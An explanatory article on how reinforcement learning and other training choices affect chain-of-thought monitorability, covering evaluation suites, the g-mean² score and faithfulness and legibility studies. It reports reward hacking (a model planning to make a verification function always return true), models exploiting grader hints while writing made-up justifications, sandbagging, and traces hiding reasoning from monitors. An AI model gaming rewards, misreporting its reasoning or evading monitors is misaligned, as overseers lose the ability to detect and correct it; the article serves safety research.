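# How reinforcement learning and other training choices change chain-of-thought monitorability

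## What monitorability is and how it is measured

Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well a reader can predict an AI model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer a question or act. Developers run a second model over that text to look for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to tamper with a test or mislead a user. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already monitors its most capable models and the agents it runs internally in this way.

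How much a reader can learn from a model's chain of thought depends on how developers trained the model. Training that makes a model better at mathematics or programming also changes what it writes before it answers, and that writing may not stay informative.

### Reasoning models and their training

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing. The model gains knowledge from this and learns to write roughly as people do. Developers then commonly fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, selected set of examples. For a reasoning model, these include worked solutions that give the reasoning before the answer. Fine-tuning on examples generated by another model is called distillation.

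The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure assigns each attempt a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the text of high-reward attempts more likely. OpenAI says this stage taught its GPT-5 reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. A reasoning model's chain of thought, or trace, is the text it writes before it answers or acts. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Developers also save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, which let them compare earlier and later versions.

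Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, such as whether a program passes its tests. It still changes the content of the trace, because the algorithm reinforces whole attempts. If attempts that include a check of the arithmetic succeed more often, checking becomes more common. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes the procedure as a search for the traces most likely to end in a high-reward answer. Any training signal, direct or indirect, that makes some trace contents more likely than others puts optimisation pressure on the trace. Outcome rewards favour text that helps the model succeed, whereas a penalty for suspicious-looking reasoning would favour text that looks innocent.

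Reward hacking means obtaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring procedure instead of doing the intended task. *CoT Monitoring* reproduces a real case from the training of a leading OpenAI model. The model wrote in its trace that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" the matter by making the verification function always return true. A monitor built on GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, caught this from the trace. If later training had removed the incriminating sentences but not the cheating, the result would have been obfuscation, in which the misbehaviour continues but the trace no longer reveals it.

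### Monitorability, faithfulness and readability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as the ability of a monitor to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The monitor is a model that reads the agent's trace, its actions, or both. The property may be misbehaviour, such as deception, or something harmless, such as whether the agent relied on a hint. Monitorability depends on both models, so a score always applies to a specific pair of agent and monitor. A clearer trace raises monitorability, and so does a more capable monitor reading the same trace.

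Much of the earlier research studied faithfulness rather than monitorability. Faithfulness is how well the trace reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer. Guan and colleagues use an example to show why a monitor can work without full faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication has learned that 2 × 2 = 4 and leaves that step out of its trace. The trace is an incomplete record of the computation, but a monitor that has also learned this product can still follow everything that matters.

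METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this on a larger scale in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). The researchers gave three models mathematics questions that each had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the clue. The traces often did not acknowledge this, which counts as unfaithful under a strict definition. Yet a detector that saw the question, trace and output, but not the clue, identified 99.3% of the runs that used the clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. It still caught about 99% when the clues were so simple that the models could understand them without written reasoning, even though strict faithfulness was often low in these cases. However, the models tended to ignore clues, so METR used what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to make them rely on the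 clues. This prompt may also have led the models to mention the clues more than they otherwise would.

Successful monitoring does not establish faithfulness either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) added a false claim to exam questions, saying that an expert endorsed a particular wrong option. A monitor correctly classified all 22 selected cases by whether the model had switched to that option. But a rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's perfect score gave no evidence that the trace had contributed anything. Seven attempts to find the mechanism inside the model failed, and the faithfulness of the traces remained unverified.

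A readable trace does not always help a monitor detect errors. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a model analysed computer code for security flaws and claimed that null characters embedded in a string would make the program reserve too little memory. The explanation reads well but is wrong, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character, so the reserved space is enough. A jury of three OpenAI models unanimously accepted the analysis, although the jury had the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Two human reviews rejected it. Across the three models tested, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. This task required judging technical correctness, which may well be harder for a monitor than spotting a plan to cheat.

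A trace can also be complete but unreadable to the person who needs it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. A trace in a language other than the user's can score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. On hard problems that the models had solved correctly, the five models tested averaged above 95% of the maximum on both scores. Counting only correct answers keeps a model's confusion on hard problems from lowering the scores, but it also excludes many of the runs that an overseer would worry about.

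Readability scores can depend on technical details unrelated to training. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into its traces before giving a coherent answer. A later research note, *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, reran the R1 experiment with the same code and changed only the company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and the extreme cases disappeared. At least some of the gibberish therefore probably came from the hosting rather than R1's training.

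### Why traces should be informative

The strongest theoretical argument for chain-of-thought monitorability is based on the architecture of transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information can move up the stack and forward to later tokens, but it cannot move from a late layer back to an early one. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model must output it as a token, which then becomes new input. Any long enough series of steps that each depend on the previous one must therefore pass through the text.

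*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) builds on this argument. It is a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations. It argues that transformers must use the trace as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that humans can understand the trace by default. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second has a weaker basis because it depends on the habit of human-like writing that models learn in pretraining, and a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

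METR's clue experiment supports the necessity argument. The researchers built 131 clues of varying difficulty, some too hard for the models to use without written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with clues that hard, they found three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and they suspected that those three might be mislabeled.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the argument. It guarantees only that some of the reasoning is written down, so the incriminating part could remain in the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) while the trace contains only harmless steps. Some dangerous actions also need little reasoning, and the number of such actions will grow as models learn to do more without writing.

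When a model could do a task without writing out its reasoning, monitoring relies on the model's tendency to write it out anyway. For these tasks, it matters whether developers grade the chain of thought. Developers train a model's answers to be helpful and inoffensive, so an answer that admits to cheating lowers the reward. If they never score the chain of thought, the same admission there doesn't lower the reward, and training doesn't directly discourage it. OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a private space in which a person can think without fear of punishment.

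OpenAI also has some evidence that traces reveal more than answers do. After a task, it asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint. Monitoring improved more when the monitor could read the new trace from each follow-up than when it saw only the new answer. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it tried only a few question formats.

### Why the position paper called monitorability fragile

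Both arguments depend on current training methods and architectures, and Korbak and colleagues warned in July 2025 that either could change. Their first concern was the scaling up of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards only success. Earlier training relied on human-written text and human ratings, which pulled models towards language that people understand. With enough outcome-based training, a model may drift towards shorthand or private notation that works better for the model but is harder for people to read. The paper cites earlier experiments in which models trained on outcome rewards moved away from legible English.

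Developers might also grade the trace deliberately, to make it shorter, more orderly or less offensive. Training would then push the trace to look a certain way, whether or not that reflects how the model reaches its decisions. Korbak and colleagues allow that such training might make models safer, and that a large gain in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability.

Training can put pressure on the trace even when no reward depends on it. The same parameters generate both the trace and the answer, so training the answer to please a rater may also change the trace. If human raters see traces, their reactions can affect their ratings and the reward models trained on those ratings. Developers can also unintentionally select for concealment if they use a monitor to find reward hacking and then fix the tasks where it occurs. Over several training runs, this removes the hacks that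 show up in traces and leaves those that don't.

New architectures could invalidate the necessity argument, because researchers have built models that carry out long chains of reasoning in their activations without turning each step into text. Models might also write out less of their reasoning, or disguise what they must write out, if they detect that a monitor is reading it.

These were mostly predictions, and the paper offered little data on how much pressure it takes to damage monitorability. It recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release, even if that means going back to an earlier checkpoint when monitorability falls during training.

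### OpenAI's evaluation suite

In December 2025, OpenAI published the most extensive attempt to measure monitorability, a suite of 13 evaluations spread over 24 environments. Each environment is a set of tasks with its own rules and scoring. The evaluations fall into three groups, based on how the researchers determine what the monitor should find.

An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the model's input and tests whether the monitor can tell from the trace why the behaviour changed. For example, researchers might ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times, with and without a note that a professor favours option B. If the model chooses B much more often with the note, the note caused the increase, and a monitorable trace should show its influence.

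Process evaluations use tasks that can be solved in only a few ways. For example, if a math problem can be solved only with certain theorems, experts list the possible solution paths beforehand, and a model that solves the problem must have followed one of them. The monitor has to work out which steps the model took.

An outcome-property evaluation requires a reliable check on what the model did. In a coding task, researchers can inspect whether the program cheats its tests, and then whether a monitor finds evidence of an intention to cheat in the trace or the actions. This type of evaluation comes closest to the practical use of monitoring, but any error in the check also makes the score less accurate. If a supposedly impossible test has an honest solution, the evaluation will count a monitor's correct verdict of no cheating as a miss.

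OpenAI found that in almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Results varied by subject, and monitorability was very low on Scruples, which tests whether monitors can detect reasoning aimed at pleasing the user. OpenAI also acknowledges that the tasks may be unrealistic and that models may recognise them as tests. Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets in April 2026, along with code for computing the scores. For its future frontier reasoning models, OpenAI has committed to reporting results from the suite in the system cards, which describe how it tested each model.

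### The g-mean² score

The suite reports monitorability as a number called g-mean². The true positive rate is the share of runs with the property, here called bad runs, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of good runs that it leaves alone. The score is their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a monitor reads 100 bad runs and 100 good ones. It flags 80 of the bad runs, so its true positive rate is 0.8. It flags 10 of the good runs and leaves the other 90 unflagged, so its true negative rate is 0.9. Its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This product is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, which is where the score gets its name.

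Because the two rates are multiplied, a monitor scores well only if both are high. A monitor that flags everything catches every bad run but clears no good one, so it scores 1 × 0 = 0, whereas a plain average would give it 0.5. A monitor that flags a random fraction p of all runs scores p × (1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half, the equivalent of a coin toss. A monitor that scores 0.25 may therefore be guessing at random. By the same formula, METR's clue detector would score about 0.96.

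The more familiar F1 score combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged runs that really are bad. *CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post, argues for g-mean over F1 because g-mean separates monitorability from how often the model misbehaves. The monitor from the example above has an F1 of 0.84 on 100 bad and 100 good runs. If the model improves so that only 10 runs in 1,000 are bad, and the monitor's two rates stay the same, the monitor catches 8 bad runs and wrongly flags 99 good ones, and F1 falls to 0.14. The traces are no harder to read, and g-mean² is still 0.72. This stability is essential for comparing checkpoints, because training often changes how frequently a model misbehaves.

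Someone running the monitor still has to deal with 99 false alarms for 8 real ones, and g-mean² does not reflect this. Whether it matters depends on how disruptive an alarm is. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false positives can still be useful where it is easy to have the model try again.

### Rare misbehaviour and noisy scores

G-mean² does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, but its estimate is less precise when misbehavior is rare. If 100 runs contain misbehavior, detecting one more raises the true positive rate by 0.01. If only 5 do, it raises the rate by 0.2, so chance in a single run can look like a real change in the model. OpenAI therefore reports no score for a process or outcome-property evaluation with fewer than three positive cases, which is still a very low minimum.

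In intervention evaluations, rarity of the target behaviour can bias the score downwards as well as make it noisier, and Guan and colleagues explain how the bias arises. They run the model on each problem 30 times without the intervention and 30 times with it, then estimate the effect by subtracting the rate of the target behaviour without the intervention from the rate with it. If a model chooses option B in 6 of 30 runs without a hint and in 24 of 30 with it, the estimated effect is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Dividing this by 0.8, the rate with the hint, suggests that the hint caused three quarters of the B answers in the hinted runs.

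Suppose the hint has no effect and the model picks B a fifth of the time either way. The number of runs that pick B will still typically differ by about three between the two sets by chance, and the difference will be positive in roughly half of such problems. OpenAI's original method kept every problem with a positive estimate, so it included many where the model had not responded to the hint. The monitor correctly found no sign of the hint in those traces, but this was scored as a failure to detect it.

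One remedy is to keep only problems whose estimated effect is large compared with its statistical uncertainty. The threshold was set at 1.96 standard errors, the conventional value. This removes most of the spurious problems, but the remaining spurious ones passed because chance inflated their estimated effects. Calculating the score from the same runs therefore inflates the score too, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

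The April 2026 release avoids it by splitting the runs at random. Of the 30 runs in each set, 18 only determine whether the problem qualifies under the 1.96 rule. The other 12 supply the score, if they also show a positive effect. Luck that helped a problem qualify therefore doesn't carry over to the second group. By a rough calculation, about one in a hundred problems with no real effect should survive both steps, compared with nearly half under the old rule. The drawback is that each surviving problem contributes fewer runs to the score. If fewer than 10% of the problems show a usable effect, OpenAI withholds the result.

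The correction changed the interpretation of one earlier finding. On an evaluation of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers, monitorability had appeared to fall late in a large reinforcement learning run. Manual inspection showed that many of the late wrong answers did not match the one the prompt had hinted at, which suggests they were ordinary mistakes. Under the new filter, too few problems qualify from about training step 600 onwards, and the apparent fall disappears from the results. This does not show that monitorability held up, because the model had become too unresponsive to the intervention for the test to measure it.

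Such gaps will become more common as models become better behaved. OpenAI falls back on evaluations of ordinary tasks that involve no misbehaviour, though it considers how well these predict real failures an open question. Researchers also use indirect measures that do not require a model to misbehave. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* studies one of these, CoT controllability, which is how often a model can change its trace as instructed while still doing the task. Another is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning.

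## Longer reinforcement learning on outcomes

When developers reward only outcomes, a model gains no reward for keeping its chain of thought informative. The chain of thought still changes as training continues, and whether it becomes more or less useful to a monitor depends on opposing side effects of the training.

### Why the effect could go either way

Outcome rewards reinforce written reasoning when it helps the model succeed. As useful steps become more common, the chain of thought contains more of what the answer depends on, which gives a monitor more relevant text to read. This effect should be largest on problems that the model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning.

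OpenAI describes several factors that could have the opposite effect. If developers limit the time or number of tokens a model may use, they give it an incentive to reason less. The model may also get high rewards more easily by avoiding lines of reasoning that tend to lead to bad outcomes. Suppose a coding model sometimes writes that a test looks easy to cheat, and half of the cheating attempts that follow fail. If these attempts get less reward on average than honest ones, training makes the sentence rarer, even though no one graded it. The model may also stop cheating, or it may keep using the cheats that work without writing the sentence.

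The trace can also drift at random. The training algorithm uses a limited number of attempts to estimate how to adjust the model, so each estimate contains some chance error. Later training tends to correct errors that lower the success rate. But if two ways of wording a step work equally well, they earn the same reward on average, and many small errors can add up to shift the model from one to the other.

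The balance may shift during training. A model that has only begun to use its trace has a lot to gain from using it better. This gain shrinks as the model improves, while the other effects continue. If the balance does shift this way, monitorability would rise early and then level off or fall.

### Faithfulness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested whether outcome rewards make traces more faithful. The researchers added hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. For troubling hints, such as a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted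 the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving hints out for brevity.

The researchers noticed that the models seldom used these unfaithful traces to reach their answers. They reasoned that training on harder problems would make a model rely more on its trace and therefore mention hints more often. To test this, they trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult math and coding problems, rewarding it only for outcomes.

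Faithfulness rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. These gains sound large because both scores started below 20%. Faithfulness then levelled off despite much more training, with the model mentioning the hint in 28% of cases on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In another experiment, Anthropic trained the model to hack its reward. The prompts contained a pointer to a wrong answer, for example in a snippet of grading code, and the training rewarded that answer. The model learned to exploit the pointer on more than 99% of prompts. In more than half of the environments, it mentioned the hack in fewer than 2% of its traces and often made up a justification instead. Given a medical question about what increases cancer risk and a hint towards the wrong option, fish, it might argue at length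 that fish was correct.

The OpenAI model, by contrast, wrote about its plan to "fudge" a verification function. The difficulty of the cheating probably explains much of the difference. Faking a function takes some planning, whereas a model can choose option C without writing down why. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks were too easy to require written reasoning, and that a model might be unable to hide its reasoning on harder ones. METR's experiment with difficult clues supports this.

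Anthropic's measure is also stricter than monitorability, because it counts any trace that leaves out the hint as unfaithful. In one of the paper's examples, the model works towards the correct option and then abruptly switches to the rewarded one without giving a reason, which a capable monitor might flag as suspicious. A long and plausible argument for the wrong answer would be harder to catch, and outcome rewards alone did not discourage such arguments.

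### Two frontier training runs at OpenAI

In December 2025, OpenAI reported results from a broader set of tests and much larger training runs. It measured monitorability at checkpoints from two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs, which the blog post *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* identifies as the runs behind o3 and GPT-5.1. Average monitorability increased in the initial steps and then changed little.

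OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not materially degrade monitorability. It added that the results "represent only two datapoints" and that much larger runs could still degrade it. OpenAI found lower monitorability in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026.

The early rise followed by a plateau resembles Anthropic's result, even though Anthropic counted mentions of a hint and OpenAI measured whether a monitor could detect a range of behaviours. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one particular test.

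*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* originally gave a more favourable summary of OpenAI's findings, but its author revised it after a commenter, Bronson Schoen, objected to what the average left out. The revised version says that traces became shorter and monitorability fell on some tasks that the models could complete with less reasoning, such as GPQA with a hint that gives away the answer.

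The average can stay flat despite such declines. Suppose monitorability rises by 0.02 in 20 environments and falls by 0.1 in the other four. The average over all 24 does not change, but a developer who relies on monitoring in those four is worse off. The blog post argues that monitorability should decline first on tasks where reasoning is optional, and that these tasks will become more common as models become more capable. If so, a decline on these tasks is better evidence about future models than the average is.

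The size of the decline on hinted questions is uncertain. OpenAI measured it with its original method, so the bias that caused the apparent late decline on the sandbagging evaluation may also account for some of the fall on GPQA. That bias would not explain why the traces became shorter.

Another criticism is that the paper's evaluations focus on unusually incriminating behaviour. It came from a commenter who had disagreed with OpenAI's conclusion while reviewing the paper. A model that skips a unit test (a small automatic check of a program) may write "Let's hack", which a monitor can easily recognise, but a model that subtly sabotages a research project might write nothing so clear. The commenter said that researchers probably spent hundreds of hours finding unambiguous evidence of misalignment in Apollo Research and OpenAI's earlier study of scheming.

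The commenter believed that monitorability had clearly degraded for this kind of misalignment and wanted someone to build an evaluation for it, but gave examples rather than a measurement. The criticism therefore narrows the range of cases OpenAI's result covers, but doesn't establish how large the decline is outside that range.

### Which training data produces the gains

Researchers outside the large companies can't repeat a frontier training run, but they can vary the training of small models. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) examined whether the early rise occurs with any training data. They started from two open models that had already learned to write long traces, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (1.5 billion).

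The researchers trained separate copies of each model on mathematics, code, science or instruction following (satisfying explicit constraints on the answer). They trained other copies on all four together, or on all except instruction following. Each run lasted 800 steps and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was the monitor, and the researchers scored it with g-mean². Most of the tests placed hints in the prompt.

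The gains below are averages over both models on tests of science, code and some general knowledge. The early gain is the increase from the starting score to the highest score in the first 300 steps. The late gain is the further change from that peak.

| Training data | Early gain (steps 0–300) | Late gain (steps 300–800) |
|---|---|---|
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
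| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably somewhat too high because they use the best of several noisy measurements. Even an unchanged model would show a small gain by this method. Comparisons between the rows are more reliable, since the same bias affects all of them.

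However, monitorability fell when Qwen3-4B trained only on science, slightly on science questions and substantially on the code and sandbagging tests. Monitorability kept improving for longest with the mixture of all four types of data, which suggests that varied data matters most after the early gains have run out.

Instruction-following data helped in most comparisons. Adding it to the mixture raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.633 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.500 for the smaller model. Training each model for 600 steps on the other three types of data and then for 600 steps on instruction following alone gave the highest peaks, 0.639 and 0.566. These models had 1,200 steps of training instead of 800, so the extra training may explain part of their advantage.

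When trained on instruction-following data alone, the smaller model peaked at 0.388 and did worse than with the mixture that left this data out. The benefit of this data did not come from being good at following instructions. Among models that had not trained on it, those that followed instructions better were no more monitorable, and sometimes less.

General capability also predicted monitorability poorly, so a developer can't assume that a more capable checkpoint is easier to monitor. Performance rose throughout most of the runs, but its correlation with monitorability was positive for some subjects and negative for others, and the pattern differed between the two models. Training the smaller model only on instruction following raised its monitorability and substantially lowered its performance.

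Monitorability depended heavily on the difficulty of the training problems. Xiong and colleagues grouped mathematics problems by how often the smaller model solved them in 16 attempts, and trained copies of the model on each group for 400 steps. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems, which the model solved at least half the time, and 0.21 after training on hard ones. On mathematics tests, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06. A monitor could score 0.25 by guessing, so at 0.06 it was probably missing nearly all uses of the hint.

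The researchers suspect that a model trained on hard problems succeeds too rarely for the rewards to shape its reasoning. This matters for frontier training because developers need increasingly hard problems to improve a model that has mastered the easier ones. But these problems were hard for a very small model, and a stronger model would earn rewards on them much more often.

Harder test questions also lowered monitorability, as they had lowered faithfulness in Anthropic's study. This is consistent with the argument that difficult tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, which helps a monitor only when the behaviour it is looking for requires that reasoning. In METR's experiment, using the clue was itself difficult. A hint that simply names the answer is easy to use however hard the question is, so the model can follow it without writing anything down.

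### Interpreting a rising score

Xiong and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models that accompanied higher monitorability. On most tests, checkpoints with lower entropy had higher monitorability scores. Lower entropy means that a model concentrates its probability on fewer possible continuations, so it writes similar text each time. The correlation between entropy and monitorability reached about −0.82 for the smaller model on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes the model easier to monitor by narrowing its output to a few regular patterns of reasoning, rather than by teaching it anything specifically about being transparent.

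They also measured attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh earlier tokens when it produces the next one. In the more monitorable checkpoints, attention to the prompt was higher during both the trace and the answer, while attention to the trace was lower during the answer.

This suggests a less reassuring explanation for rising scores. In most of these tests, the monitor must detect a hint in the prompt. A model that attends more closely to its prompt may be more likely to mention the hint, which raises the monitor's score. But the answer may still come directly from the prompt, with the trace as a plausible commentary on it. Xiong and colleagues warn that such a score could create a "false sense of monitorability".

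A rising score on hint-based tests means that a monitor has become better at telling when something in the prompt influenced the model. It is weaker evidence that the monitor can detect a plan the model forms without any cue in the prompt, which is the case that worries overseers most. This limitation affects OpenAI's suite less because the suite also includes tests based on the required solution steps and on what the model did.

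Xiong and colleagues also report evidence to the contrary. They altered the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the model's final answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability generally did better on this test, which suggests their answers depended on the trace. Results for the smaller model varied more between subjects.

This direct intervention is stronger evidence about causes than attention, because a model can attend to text that has little effect on its answer. But a model could pass the test by copying the last line of its trace while ignoring the reasoning before it. The claim that the gains do not come from greater reliance on the trace is therefore plausible but unsettled. The entropy and attention results also can't establish what made the traces easier to monitor, because they are correlations between checkpoints and many things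 change together during training.

### When the answer does not depend on the trace

A more detailed test of reliance cuts the trace off at many points instead of changing only its ending. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used this method before and after training. They call their measure the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR. For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its final answer when it has only the question and the first k tokens of the trace. With the whole trace, this probability is p_T. The score is the average difference between the two:

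CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, at most 1. If the model is 95% certain of its answer at the first token and stays there, CIR is 0 because the rest of the trace doesn't change the probability. If the model gives that answer a probability of 5% for the first nine tenths of the trace and 95% after that, CIR is about 0.64.

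The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether a reader could reach an answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the stated answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to infer it, once with the original question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same result and 0 otherwise. A low score is a clear sign of a vague trace, but a high score is weak evidence of good reasoning because a trace can leave out some steps and still pass.

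Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had not previously learned to write separate reasoning traces, on each of 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it began writing its reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller improvements, both tended to fall substantially.

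On geometry problems, for example, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations of lines and their intersection, and its answer depended on these calculations. But on matrix manipulation, it became more accurate while its traces shrank to a general plan or a partial restatement of the instructions.

The researchers suspected that the model did not need written reasoning for many of the tasks, so they trained another copy to answer without a reasoning trace. On the tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this copy did about as well as the one that reasoned, or better. Outcome rewards had made the model better at getting the answer, and the trace contributed little to that.

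A trace can help a monitor even if it doesn't affect the model's answer. For example, a model might decide instantly to follow a hint and still mention the hint in its trace. But the reward no longer helps preserve the content of such a trace, because the model would get the same reward if it wrote something else. This may explain why OpenAI found that monitorability was stable on average but declined on tasks where reasoning was optional. The explanation needs testing on larger models, since training a 3-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles is very different from a frontier training run.

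### Drift in readability

If the reward doesn't depend on how a model words its reasoning, the wording may drift. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* compares this with how human languages change. English has changed so much that few people today can read a sentence from the ninth century, but the change was slow because speakers had to remain understandable to their listeners. Outcome-based training doesn't require a model's reasoning to stay understandable, so its wording could change much faster.

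DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, which makes it a natural place to look for this drift. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested 14 models on GPQA questions and found that R1-Zero was among those that often mixed non-English characters and random words into their traces. DeepSeek built both R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning caused the change.

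However, the study's author, Arun Jose, has accepted that faulty hosting contaminated his R1 results. The rerun with a different host covered only R1, so it is unclear how much of R1-Zero's gibberish came from training.

Mixing languages is also a different problem from writing nonsense. DeepSeek's models sometimes switch into Chinese mid-proof, but a monitor that can read Chinese can still follow the argument. Automated ratings may not distinguish the two problems. A researcher who tried to extend Jose's study found that different grading models gave inconsistent scores, and suspected that some penalised coherent Chinese.

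The traces of OpenAI's o3 show a stranger kind of drift, with phrases such as "we can glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", one of the examples Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025. In several traces, "watchers" seems to refer to human overseers and "fudge" to sabotage. Other words, such as "illusions" and "overshadow", seem to change meaning with the context, and the researchers could not interpret some passages.

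Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which stage of training produced this vocabulary. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to make it inevitable, because other reasoning models write differently. According to *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning*, the traces of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 became progressively easier to read, and those of Claude and Gemini remained mostly plain English. Jose suspects that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem, and adds that Anthropic may have used less reinforcement learning on extended reasoning than its competitors. In that case, Claude's readable traces would be weak evidence about the effects of using more.

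According to the same post, OpenAI found little change in average monitorability for two models, one of which was o3. A model can therefore use odd wording and still have a stable monitorability score, at least on OpenAI's tests. A monitor that recognises the usual meaning of "watchers" can flag a trace for review even if it can't interpret the rest of the sentence. This works less well when the behaviour is subtle and no obvious word signals it.

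### Whether illegible text does useful work

Illegible text would be most worrying if models used it as a private notation for reasoning, because a monitor would then miss important steps. If the text is meaningless filler, a monitor can skip it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* tested whether QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used its illegible text to reason. Jose cut each trace where it became hard to read and made the model answer immediately from only the part before the cut. Incorrect answers increased by 36%, and he concluded that the illegible portions were useful to the model.

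Cutting a trace at the first illegible passage also removes any sensible reasoning that comes later, as a commenter on the study pointed out, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the illegible text. Jose repeated the test with passages a tenth as long and got similar results, but this still removed everything after the cut. Stopping a model mid-reasoning is also unlike anything in its training, which could itself cause mistakes.

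Jose's other experiment suggests the opposite. He had QwQ answer every question 100 times and compared the readability of each trace with whether the answer was correct. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. If the model had developed a notation that worked better than ordinary language, its least readable traces should have led to correct answers more often, so Jose considers such a notation unlikely. He thinks the strange words may help trigger later steps of reasoning without containing any reasoning themselves.

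The rerun of the R1 experiment gives even less support to the idea that illegible reasoning is useful to the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* found that the host with readable traces also produced better answers, with 28.8% incorrect compared with 40.3% in the original data. On the questions where the original traces had been least readable, the error rate was 48%, compared with 78% originally. Jose replied that illegible reasoning could work worse than legible reasoning and still help the model somewhat. Even that much help would be a problem if a monitor could not read the reasoning.

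Training experiments provide a cleaner test because researchers can watch the gibberish appear. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* (2026) describes an attempt to produce illegible but useful reasoning in two small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The most effective method was raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. On primary-school arithmetic problems, several runs with a temperature of 1.5 and an extra reward for varied output produced more and more nonsense, while accuracy held steady or improved.

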